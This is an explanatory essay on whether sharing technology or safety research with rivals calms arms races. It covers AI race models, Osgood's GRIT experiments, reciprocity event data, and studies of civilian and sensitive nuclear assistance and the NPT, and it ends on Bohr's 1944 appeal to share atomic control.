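More safety knowledge reliably helps once states would deploy the powerful version anyway. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so shared safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. This is a problem for engagement, because moderate rivals are probably the most willing to share. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes holding back safety results until they reduce the danger substantially, or working on the weaker version so that states prefer it. They give autonomous weapons as a possible example, because armies that now keep a human in control for fear of mistakes might stop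 after a partial improvement. The argument is plausible, but the model cannot show how often governments behave this way. There is a similar dispute about nuclear locks, because a state that trusts its locks might take more risks with its weapons.

Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that the type of safety work matters. In their model, reducing the danger of being a given distance beyond the safety threshold makes racing more attractive, much as risk compensation would. Faster safety research moves the threshold itself more quickly, which favours restraint because firms that keep pace with it can advance faster. Even very fast safety research does not rule out a race if each firm expects the other to race.

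*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on close races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead increases the danger unless enmity is low enough for full safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind can still win by deploying the technology it has, and it will take that gamble if it is desperate and reasonably capable. Catching up lets it achieve the same performance more safely and improves its chance of winning if it waits. Helping a bitter rival catch up could therefore reduce the risk, though helping one that had been too weak to compete could increase it.

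*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some behavioural support to the idea that a laggard takes more risks out of desperation. It reports that participants who were behind in a simplified AI race showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development. This does not settle whether closing the gap makes a race safer overall, because the leader's response matters too. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may be a better policy than adjusting the gap. All three models support this, since more enmity never makes the race safer in any of them.

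### Sharing in return for restraint

In the models so far, the leader asks for nothing in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. The leader's lead stays the same, whereas in the earlier example sharing used up the lead that had allowed the leader to be careful. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons.

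The bargain may work only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader sees too little threat to share. When ordinary advances in AI are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may drop out of the race with or without a deal.

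Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can keep a rival out of a technology race by sharing technology, but not by paying it money. A leader that pays will eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to continue, and the rival can foresee this. A rival that receives technology can still re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. But the rival must accept that the leader will reach the most powerful technology first, and a government that expects this to decide its future may refuse any amount of older technology.

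Developers could also share the winnings instead of the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this idea to Armstrong and colleagues' model. A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.8, and the winner must give 0.3 of its prize to the loser. The winner keeps 0.7, and the loser's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.7, because the laggard gets 0.35 whether it overtakes or not. The risk falls from 75% to 30%. If the leader had kept its original lead of 0.6, a transfer of just 0.15 would have removed the risk. In this model, sharing benefits looks much better than sharing capability, provided the rival believes the promise. Stafford and Trager's objection to payments applies here too, because a winner with overwhelming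 power might refuse to pay.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered the extreme case in which every AI lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can get ahead, and each is exposed to all the danger its own research creates, so labs slow down to the pace they would choose together. In the paper's main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the coordinated pace, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing down, lowers the chance only to 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures show how the model works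 and do not estimate the real danger.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, eliminating the lead makes disaster certain, because a team can still win by dropping its precautions. Under Gan's complete and continuous sharing, a lab that cuts corners gains nothing that its rivals do not also get. After a single transfer that narrows the lead, the teams still compete. Real releases are likely to fall between these cases. Gan notes that labs publish late, keep some work private, and may also inform foreign rivals outside the arrangement.

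### A single winner, unified rivals and known stakes

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that one team wins and that only its precautions matter. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this for AI. Others may copy, steal or independently rediscover the first developer's work, and several developers may succeed at nearly the same time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most tasks). If being first brings less benefit, losing does less harm, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

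But having several winners would not necessarily make the world safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk. When enmity is high, both states invest less in safety in this version, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. This strengthens the case for sharing safety methods with a laggard that will deploy the technology anyway.

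*To regulate or not* (2019) models competing AI developers and assumes that a disaster harms only the party that causes it. Stafford and colleagues also tried this assumption and still found both risk compensation and the desperate laggard, so those results do not depend on the disaster harming everyone.

Treating each rival as a single decision-maker is a more serious simplification. A government may sign an agreement while companies on its territory keep racing each other. Gan found that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. Two governments could therefore share a lot and achieve little if their agreement did not bind the labs. Enmity can also vary within a country. Joint research might win over a rival's scientists without changing the minds of the officials who decide how fast to go.

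The models also assume that each side knows how the other values victory, defeat and disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues hide capabilities from the players but not these values, which may determine whether a race is worth running. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates the costs at which each choice serves their interests. Governments that disagree about those costs may also disagree about which choice serves their interests.

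Misjudging a rival's enmity can be dangerous in itself. Suppose a leader with a lead of 0.2 thinks its rival's enmity is 0.8 when it is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster, when it could have been completely safe. If it instead thinks the enmity is 0.2 when it is 0.8, it takes every precaution and loses the race to the rival, which chooses a safety level just under 0.8. The risk of disaster is then only about 20%. A leader that cares mostly about winning will fear the second mistake more, even though the first is far more dangerous for everyone. Costly signals from the rival could help by giving the leader a reason to believe that it can be careful without losing the race.

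## Experiments on conciliatory moves

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race, which he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side would make a series of limited concessions without negotiating them first, and would invite the other to respond in kind. The proposal is based on the spiral model and the hope that repeated friendly acts will draw friendly replies.

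### Osgood's rules

Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government picks a step that its rival does not expect. It publicly announces the step beforehand as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, invites some response, and then does what it announced. If the rival responds, the next step can carry more risk. Otherwise, the government continues for a considerable time without raising the risk. The steps should cover science, culture, trade and law as well as weapons, and different parts of the world. Osgood also required sincerity, because he thought that allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence.

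Announcing a step in advance lets the rival compare words with deeds. Persistence matters because a distrustful rival may need to see more than one concession. Making the level of risk depend on the rival's response limits what a hostile state can gain by accepting concessions and offering none in return. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

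Small, reversible steps are weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a hostile government can safely take them too. One of Osgood's own examples partly avoids this problem. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports his suggestion that the United States make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first. A government planning a surprise attack would lose a great deal by doing that. Another of his examples was to withdraw from some foreign bases, which the rival could copy. A 1965 article, *Unilateral Initiatives*, made it a condition that each step be small enough for the other side to answer in kind. The article also warned against raising military spending on the assumption that the enemy was about to attack, which would presumably undercut the conciliatory message.

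### Games against a programmed opponent

Psychologists soon tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory, mostly with prisoner's dilemmas that two players repeat many times. Repetition matters because a player who cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

In 1968 Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used a version of the game in which players could turn missiles into factories. They compared a programmed opponent that matched the player's moves with one that went slightly further than matching. This comparison matters most for testing GRIT, because if matching does just as well, the unilateral part of the proposal adds little. Their results favoured conciliation when the opponent also announced its moves honestly. Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory work in 1978 and judged it broadly favourable to Osgood's rules.

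In another experiment, players imposed penalties on a programmed opponent that either did not retaliate, retaliated with an equal penalty, or retaliated with a fixed penalty of five or twenty points. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, players who had met equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had met fixed penalties. The difference then faded, presumably because the opponent kept its promises even when players exploited them. However, an opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a conciliatory state must first show it can retaliate, and somewhat better support to the idea that it must respond once someone abuses its concessions. Osgood's rule about persisting regardless could be dangerous if a government followed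 it without his rule about limiting the risk.

### Testing whether strangers can reassure each other

These games cannot show whether two frightened parties would come to cooperate, because a programmed opponent has no fears. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes studied that question by testing Kydd's model of reassurance on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random and made each one either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type, but only the probability that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The table gives a player's payoffs in the second and final round.

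| | The other cooperates | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign player cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Benign player refuses | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile player cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Hostile player refuses | $1.00 | $0.33 |

With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate if the other is more likely than not to do the same. The first round offered the same choices, with stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice these amounts. Each player then saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent prize, and stated how confident they were in the guess.

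Players learned from cooperative moves, and they learned more when those moves put more money at risk. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round were benign, because hostile players also cooperated so they could cheat later, when more money was available. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85%, but many benign players were unwilling to take the risk. Benign pairs were therefore most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts.

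Pairs of benign players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. In theory, two benign players should always have cooperated in the final round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. With all levels of trust combined, the actual rate peaked at just over 40%. Where each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, it peaked at 54%. Where the chance was one-third, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This low-trust result should worry advocates of engagement most, because Kydd had argued that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start.

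Some players expected the worst. Benign players refused to cooperate first 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating was the better choice, given how people actually played. In one high-trust condition, refusing earned an average of $0.65, while cooperating would have earned $0.91. Dislike of risk could explain some of these refusals, but the refusers also read the evidence badly. After seeing the other player cooperate, their confidence that the player was benign rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points for players who had cooperated themselves. The refusers guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes concluded that some people are disposed to worst-case thinking and that the situation does not force it on everyone. If so, an offer that fails with one leader might succeed with the next.

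This experiment tested Kydd's model, but GRIT only indirectly. The players could not talk to each other, and each had only one chance to send a signal, whereas Osgood wanted a long series of announced signals.

### How hawks and doves read a concession

People also disagree about what a given concession means. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals widened the disagreement. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's general outlook and dismiss evidence that does not.

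A concession can widen the disagreement between a dove and a hawk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the dove puts the chance that a rival is benign at 60% and the hawk puts it at 30%. If both think that benign rivals make a certain concession 90% of the time and hostile ones 30%, seeing the concession raises the dove's estimate to 82% and the hawk's to 56%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 26. But if the hawk thinks hostile rivals would make the same concession 80% of the time, to put their victims off guard, the hawk's estimate rises only to 33%. With the dove still at 82%, the gap grows to 49 points.

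That hawk is not necessarily irrational. The estimate of 80% may be right, and a survey of how Americans react cannot show whether it is. In practice, the sender has to choose a concession that sceptics on the other side think a hostile state would refuse to make. This may be quite different from the concession the sender finds most painful. Kertzer and colleagues similarly conclude that successful signalling requires knowing something about the recipient.

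The public may also weigh hostile acts more heavily than friendly ones. In a survey experiment on a representative American sample, Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that respondents took aggressive acts by other states as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of conciliatory ones. This is a serious handicap for a policy like GRIT, since one hostile incident during a series of concessions could cancel out several of them.

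The reputation of the leader making the offer also matters. In the spring of 2021, 4,575 American adults took part in two survey experiments about a future dispute with Russia in the Arctic. They read that a Russian president was closing some of his bases there and then said what the United States should do with its own. The researchers randomly varied his reputation, for favouring either diplomacy or force, and the number of bases he closed.

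Respondents generally thought the dove more sincere than the hawk. When the United States was locally stronger, they were more willing to close American bases in response to a dove than to a hawk, whether the leader had closed one or five of his seven bases. When Russia was stronger, the dove had an advantage only if he closed seven of his nine bases, which reversed the local balance. If the leader closed just one, respondents strongly opposed closing American bases, whether he was a hawk or a dove. A small concession from a stronger rival may therefore do little to persuade people who feel their side is weaker to reciprocate. Bigger concessions did not narrow the hawk's disadvantage in either survey, although one might expect them to help a distrusted leader most. Other research finds that hawks can win their own voters' support for peace more easily than doves can, so foreigners may be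 least likely to believe the leaders who are best able to win support at home for an offer.

### From students to states

Trusting the wrong person in the last round at Purdue meant getting nothing instead of 33 cents, whereas a government that trusts the wrong rival may lose a war. Fear of that could make officials more cautious than students or lead them to study the evidence more carefully, so nobody should expect a cooperation rate of 54% to carry over to arms control.

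The finding that costlier signals are more persuasive is more likely to hold for officials than the shortfall in cooperation is. Yoder and Haynes argue that students are probably less practised than officials at this kind of decision and so more likely to depart from the theory. If costlier signals persuade even students, they should persuade officials. By the same reasoning, officials might cooperate more than the students did. Yoder and Haynes also cite research by Alex Mintz and colleagues, who found that military officers and students gather information and reach decisions differently. That research used realistic policy scenarios, and the two groups may differ less in an abstract game with fixed payoffs.

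In other respects the laboratory makes reassurance too easy. The players knew the exact odds of facing a hostile opponent, and they could not mistake a cooperative move for anything else, whereas a government that sees a rival close a base might not know whether the closure is a concession or the base was obsolete. Each player also decided alone, while a government's decision passes through ministries, a legislature and often allies. The polarization in the Iran surveys suggests that a concession could leave such a group more divided. Surveys of the public still have some bearing on government decisions, since public opinion appears to have encouraged the Eisenhower administration to respond to Soviet approaches in the 1950s.

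The repeated games reward cooperation because a betrayal can always be punished in a later round. If rivals believe that the first to reach some technology will win for good, as in the models of technology races, there may be no later round, and results from GRIT experiments are then little help in predicting what the rivals will do.

### The exchange of 1963

Supporters of GRIT often cite the summer of 1963 as its test outside the laboratory. On 10 June, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. The Soviets also agreed to hold off atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated a treaty. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators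 had agreed on a hotline between the two capitals. The partial test ban, which permitted only underground tests, followed in August.

Khrushchev spoke of "a policy of reciprocal example". As Russia Matters notes, the two governments consulted informally before each of these initiatives but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode the Kennedy experiment, thought it ended because it succeeded too well. The Soviets began to make offers of their own, and Washington had to respond or spoil the mood. West Germany's objections grew more bitter, an election year was approaching, and by autumn the exchange was stalling.

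It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says that he knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his National Security Adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Both accounts could be true, since Kennedy may have read the book without telling Bundy. If Bundy was right about the planning, the events of 1963 show what one well-timed gesture can set off, but they are poor evidence for Osgood's full procedure.

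The stronger objection is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just brought both leaders close to nuclear war, which gave them good reason to want a hotline and calmer relations even without Kennedy's speech. The speed of the Soviet replies suggests that the speech triggered them. But it probably worked as well as it did because Khrushchev also wanted to ease the confrontation, and the same speech two years earlier might have achieved much less. This is an example of the selection effect, because Kennedy made his offer when the rival was unusually ready to accept it.

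The steps required little sacrifice. Neither side limited its later options, and Khrushchev's bombers mattered less now that missiles could do the same job. By Kydd's standard these were weak signals. They may have worked more like the messages in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which help when both sides want to hold back and are mainly unsure of each other. The steps did not slow the main build-up, since the American missile force kept growing. But they greatly reduced the radioactive fallout from the two countries' own tests and gave them a direct line to use in the next crisis.

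## Statistical studies of reciprocity and nuclear assistance

The exchange of 1963 was a single episode, and the missile crisis may explain much of it. To find out whether rivals usually answer friendly acts with friendly acts, researchers use event data, which are daily records of what governments do to each other. Coders, or more recently computer programs, read news reports and score each act from very hostile to very cooperative. A threat might score −4 and a signed agreement +6. Researchers then total the scores for each month and check whether one government became friendlier after the other did.

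### Did the great powers answer in kind?

Two friendly months in a row do not prove reciprocity, because governments also tend to repeat what they did before. Suppose each government's monthly friendliness score is half its own score from the previous month, which reflects routine, plus 0.3 times its rival's, which reflects reciprocity. If one government makes a single gesture worth 10, its rival responds with 3 the next month, and the two keep responding to each other in amounts that shrink over time. The rival's scores eventually add up to nearly 19, whereas without reciprocity they would add up to zero. The effect fades in either case, so relations stay better only if someone keeps making new gestures.

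Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked for reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, whereas most earlier research had covered only the two superpowers. They found that all three countries practised reciprocity between 1948 and 1989, and that their relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". Routine also explained much of their behaviour. The three relationships affected one another to different degrees, so an offer to one rival could change how another behaved.

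These results count against a strong version of the deterrence model, in which concessions mostly bring new demands. But they are averages over many mostly small acts, and they show little about how a rival responds to a major concession. News reports also cover summits and speeches much better than secret weapons work. Two governments can be friendlier in public while both keep building missiles, as the superpowers did after 1963.

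Reciprocity can also weaken. Later research found that the United States became much less likely to return conciliatory Soviet acts during the 1980s, when Gorbachev made his concessions. A forty-year average would have been a poor predictor of Washington's response to him.

*Three-Way Street* covered three countries, but *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* tested many pairs around the world. Pairs that reciprocated had more stable cooperation. They were more likely to punish an uncooperative act, but also quicker to resume cooperating after a single one. In the other pairs, countries more often exploited each other's cooperation. This fits Osgood's advice to persist after a setback. The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because countries that already get on well may find it easier to forgive.

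### Atoms for Peace

Event data mostly record gestures, so for evidence about technology researchers have turned to nuclear assistance, which governments have supplied to dozens of countries since the 1950s. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency for peaceful use. The policy that followed, known as Atoms for Peace, was the largest attempt up to that time to trade technology for a promise of restraint. The United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors and fuel, and the recipients promised not to use this help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, came to inspect many of their facilities.

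Civilian nuclear assistance risks helping a country build a bomb because civilian and military work overlap. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a country that can separate it from the used fuel (reprocessing) can use it in a weapon. A civilian programme also trains people who could later work on weapons. It may create a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for a bomb, and it gives the government a civilian reason to buy sensitive equipment abroad.

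Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) concluded that civilian nuclear help had backfired, because states that received it were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. This was true even of help that most people considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. His 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, adds case studies, including American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979 and Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986. Fuhrmann argued that suppliers unintentionally helped to spread nuclear weapons while seeking closer alliances, less influence for their adversaries or better access to oil.

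Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar pattern in 2014 for technical aid from the IAEA. States that received the agency's help with the fuel cycle (making and handling nuclear fuel) were more likely to engage in weapons activity. If the link is causal, the IAEA's aid has made it easier for states to break the promises of restraint that the agency checks.

### Help with the bomb itself

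Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower category, which he called sensitive assistance. A state received sensitive assistance if a more advanced state helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a reprocessing or uranium enrichment plant. Help with ordinary reactors did not count. Kroenig listed twelve recipients, beginning with China in 1958 and Israel in 1959.

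His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After he controlled for wealth, industry, alliances, rivalries and other factors, sensitive assistance raised the risk that a state would acquire nuclear weapons about eightfold (an increase of 711%). The estimate is imprecise, as his standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 times to 28 times. When he matched recipients with the most similar states that had received no such help, the effect was even larger, at about 13 times.

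When Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, assistance multiplied the risk by about 4.4. This smaller figure is probably more useful, because all the states compared had decided to try for a bomb. The other figures are larger partly because countries seeking sensitive help often wanted weapons already.

All these estimates rest on very few cases. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result remains statistically significant if any one of the three is left out, but not if any two are.

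The case histories make the direction of the effect more believable than the statistics alone would. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and Israel assembled its first bomb in 1967. In Pakistan, Chinese technicians stayed until an enrichment plant was fully working. They could pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Even so, nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000, although North Korea tested one in 2006.

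Kroenig got a different result for ordinary reactors. States that had help building a research or power reactor appeared less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every version of his analysis, and in some versions the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that the bargain might be working, with governments giving up the option of a bomb in return for help with research and energy. Kroenig and three other scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*, an exchange in *International Security* to which Fuhrmann also contributed.

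### Do power reactors lead to weapons?

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
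|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Miller found that countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme, while countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to start one. However, the latter countries were also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller controlled for these differences, their odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher, but the difference was far from statistically significant. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main versions of the analysis, nuclear power was associated with lower odds of seeking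 weapons.

Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes without ever pursuing a weapon, including Japan and East and West Germany. Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before it began a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They cover only about 15 programmes, so they probably cannot rule out that nuclear power makes a weapons programme moderately more likely. But they make it hard to believe that power stations have been a main route to nuclear weapons.

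### Why a reactor may hold its owner back

A nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that it also creates two political obstacles. One is that it attracts attention. Foreign spies can watch the purchases, scientists and buildings, and inspectors usually have access to the main facilities. A government that wants to avoid notice may do better without a power programme, because a country with fairly modest skills can secretly build and run centrifuges to enrich uranium.

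Iraq shows how this can mislead observers. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders noticing, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 interrupted the work.

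The other obstacle is dependence on suppliers. At the time of Miller's article, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require inspections and a commitment to peaceful use when they export. A country that broke its promises could lose its fuel and the electricity it produced. American officials saw this advantage by 1957, when the National Security Council argued in a report that leadership in civilian nuclear exports would help win acceptance of safeguards.

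This suggests a useful distinction between technology transfers that keep the recipient dependent on the supplier and those that make it self-sufficient. A supplier has continuing leverage when it provides fuel, because it can stop deliveries, but it cannot take back a bomb design. The distinction may also explain why Kroenig found opposite effects for enrichment plants and ordinary reactors.

Miller calls his evidence for the two obstacles preliminary, and both obstacles depend on what suppliers choose to do. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 1978 it began requiring its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Without that pressure, nuclear power programs might have led to weapons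 more often.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted as help. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, Kroenig counted a short list of dangerous transfers, and Miller counted power reactors. In Fuhrmann's data, more than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These include Libya and Iraq, which both sought nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann therefore counts them as recipients of civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without nuclear energy. Both authors could be right if broad nuclear cooperation makes weapons more likely and working power stations do not.

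Kroenig concedes that even the category of sensitive assistance has unclear boundaries. He gives Egypt as an example of a state that failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept turning it away. Yet he also lists Egypt as a recipient of sensitive assistance, for French help with reprocessing from 1980.

Nuclear weapons programmes are also so rare that decisions about single countries can change the results. Before Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the link between nuclear power and weapons programmes was close to statistical significance, but not when he left out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began. Miller also found that, of the countries that sought a bomb since 1954, 44% of those with nuclear power got one, compared with 37.5% of those without. If North Korea counts as having nuclear power, the figures become 50% and 28.5%. Miller counts it as having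 no energy programme, which is reasonable because it built its reactors in secret and did not connect them to power lines, but another researcher could decide differently.

Finally, a government can seek civilian help because it wants a bomb. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started weapons programmes. Miller reduced this problem by measuring reactors a year before the outcome, but a leader may plan a bomb for much longer than that. This reverse causation makes assistance look more dangerous than it is. Selection has the opposite effect, because suppliers often refuse governments they suspect, so help goes mostly to countries that were unlikely to build weapons. Nobody has measured which bias is larger. Miller's finding of no clear effect would be more convincing if reverse causation is the larger bias, and Fuhrmann's warning would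 be more convincing if selection is.

### Does joining the treaty change behaviour?

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the exchange of technology for restraint a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that only North Korea has ever withdrawn and that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

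That record may reflect which states joined more than what the treaty did. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three built weapons. States that had no interest in a bomb gave up little by signing. In Kroenig's data, members were significantly less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but this would be true even if the treaty had never changed any government's decision.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by using each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself. They then compared NPT members with non-members that seemed similarly willing. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty had some effect of its own. The CSIS article draws on their work for two possible reasons for this effect. Inspection and information exchange reduce uncertainty about what other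 states are doing and make cheating riskier, and domestic politics can also help keep a government to its promise.

Their correction improves on a simple comparison, but it can only be partial. A government may willingly sign treaties on trade or human rights and still want a bomb, and its record on other treaties would not reveal that. Nearly every state has joined the NPT, which also leaves few non-members for comparison. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies of the treaty reached varying results, and asks whether statistics can isolate its effect. A modest restraining effect is plausible, especially for governments that were undecided when they joined, but nobody can reliably estimate its size.

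### Allies, clients and rivals

Few recipients of nuclear technology were rivals of their suppliers. Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mainly wanted to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers were democracies, other democracies. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that states were more likely to give sensitive nuclear assistance when it would constrain an enemy, and less likely when it would threaten themselves. Suppliers often wanted to strengthen the recipient, which is usually not the aim of a state trying to calm an arms race.

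Some of the findings should apply to rivals. Enrichment equipment and expert training would help a hostile state build a bomb just as they would help a friendly one. The political restraints are less likely to apply, because a government that fears its supplier has good reason not to depend on it for fuel. These studies barely examine whether a rival that was given technology would show restraint in return.

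Miller's article mentions one offer to an adversary. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and an American-led consortium was to build it a power reactor. Construction began only in 2002 and stopped the following year. One case, in which the reactor was never finished, is too little evidence for a statistical estimate.

The studies also measure the wrong outcome for judging an arms race. They record whether a state began a weapons programme or acquired its first bomb, but not how fast two rivals added to their arsenals. China joined the NPT in 1992 as a nuclear power, so these results could not show any change in the size of its arsenal. If an offer persuaded two nuclear-armed states to build more slowly, none of the studies would count it as a success. They would also treat a transfer that gave an ally its first bomb as a failure, even if it had no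 effect on the supplier's own arms race.

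## The failed attempt to share control of the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949

Between 1944 and 1946, years before Atoms for Peace, American and British leaders debated making a bolder offer to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally that some of them already expected to become a rival. The proposals ranged from telling Moscow about the bomb to placing all dangerous atomic work under an international agency. None produced an agreement, and people still argue about whether the two governments missed a chance to prevent the nuclear arms race.

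### Bohr's appeal

In the autumn of 1943 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to England, where he learned that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed it, later described Bohr's reaction in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books. Bohr had friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not last into peacetime. He expected an arms race and wanted to consult the Soviet government very early, while it was still an ally. In the spring of 1944 he learned that one of those friends, Pyotr Kapitza, had invited him by letter to work in the Soviet Union. He concluded that the Soviets were already interested in practical nuclear problems.

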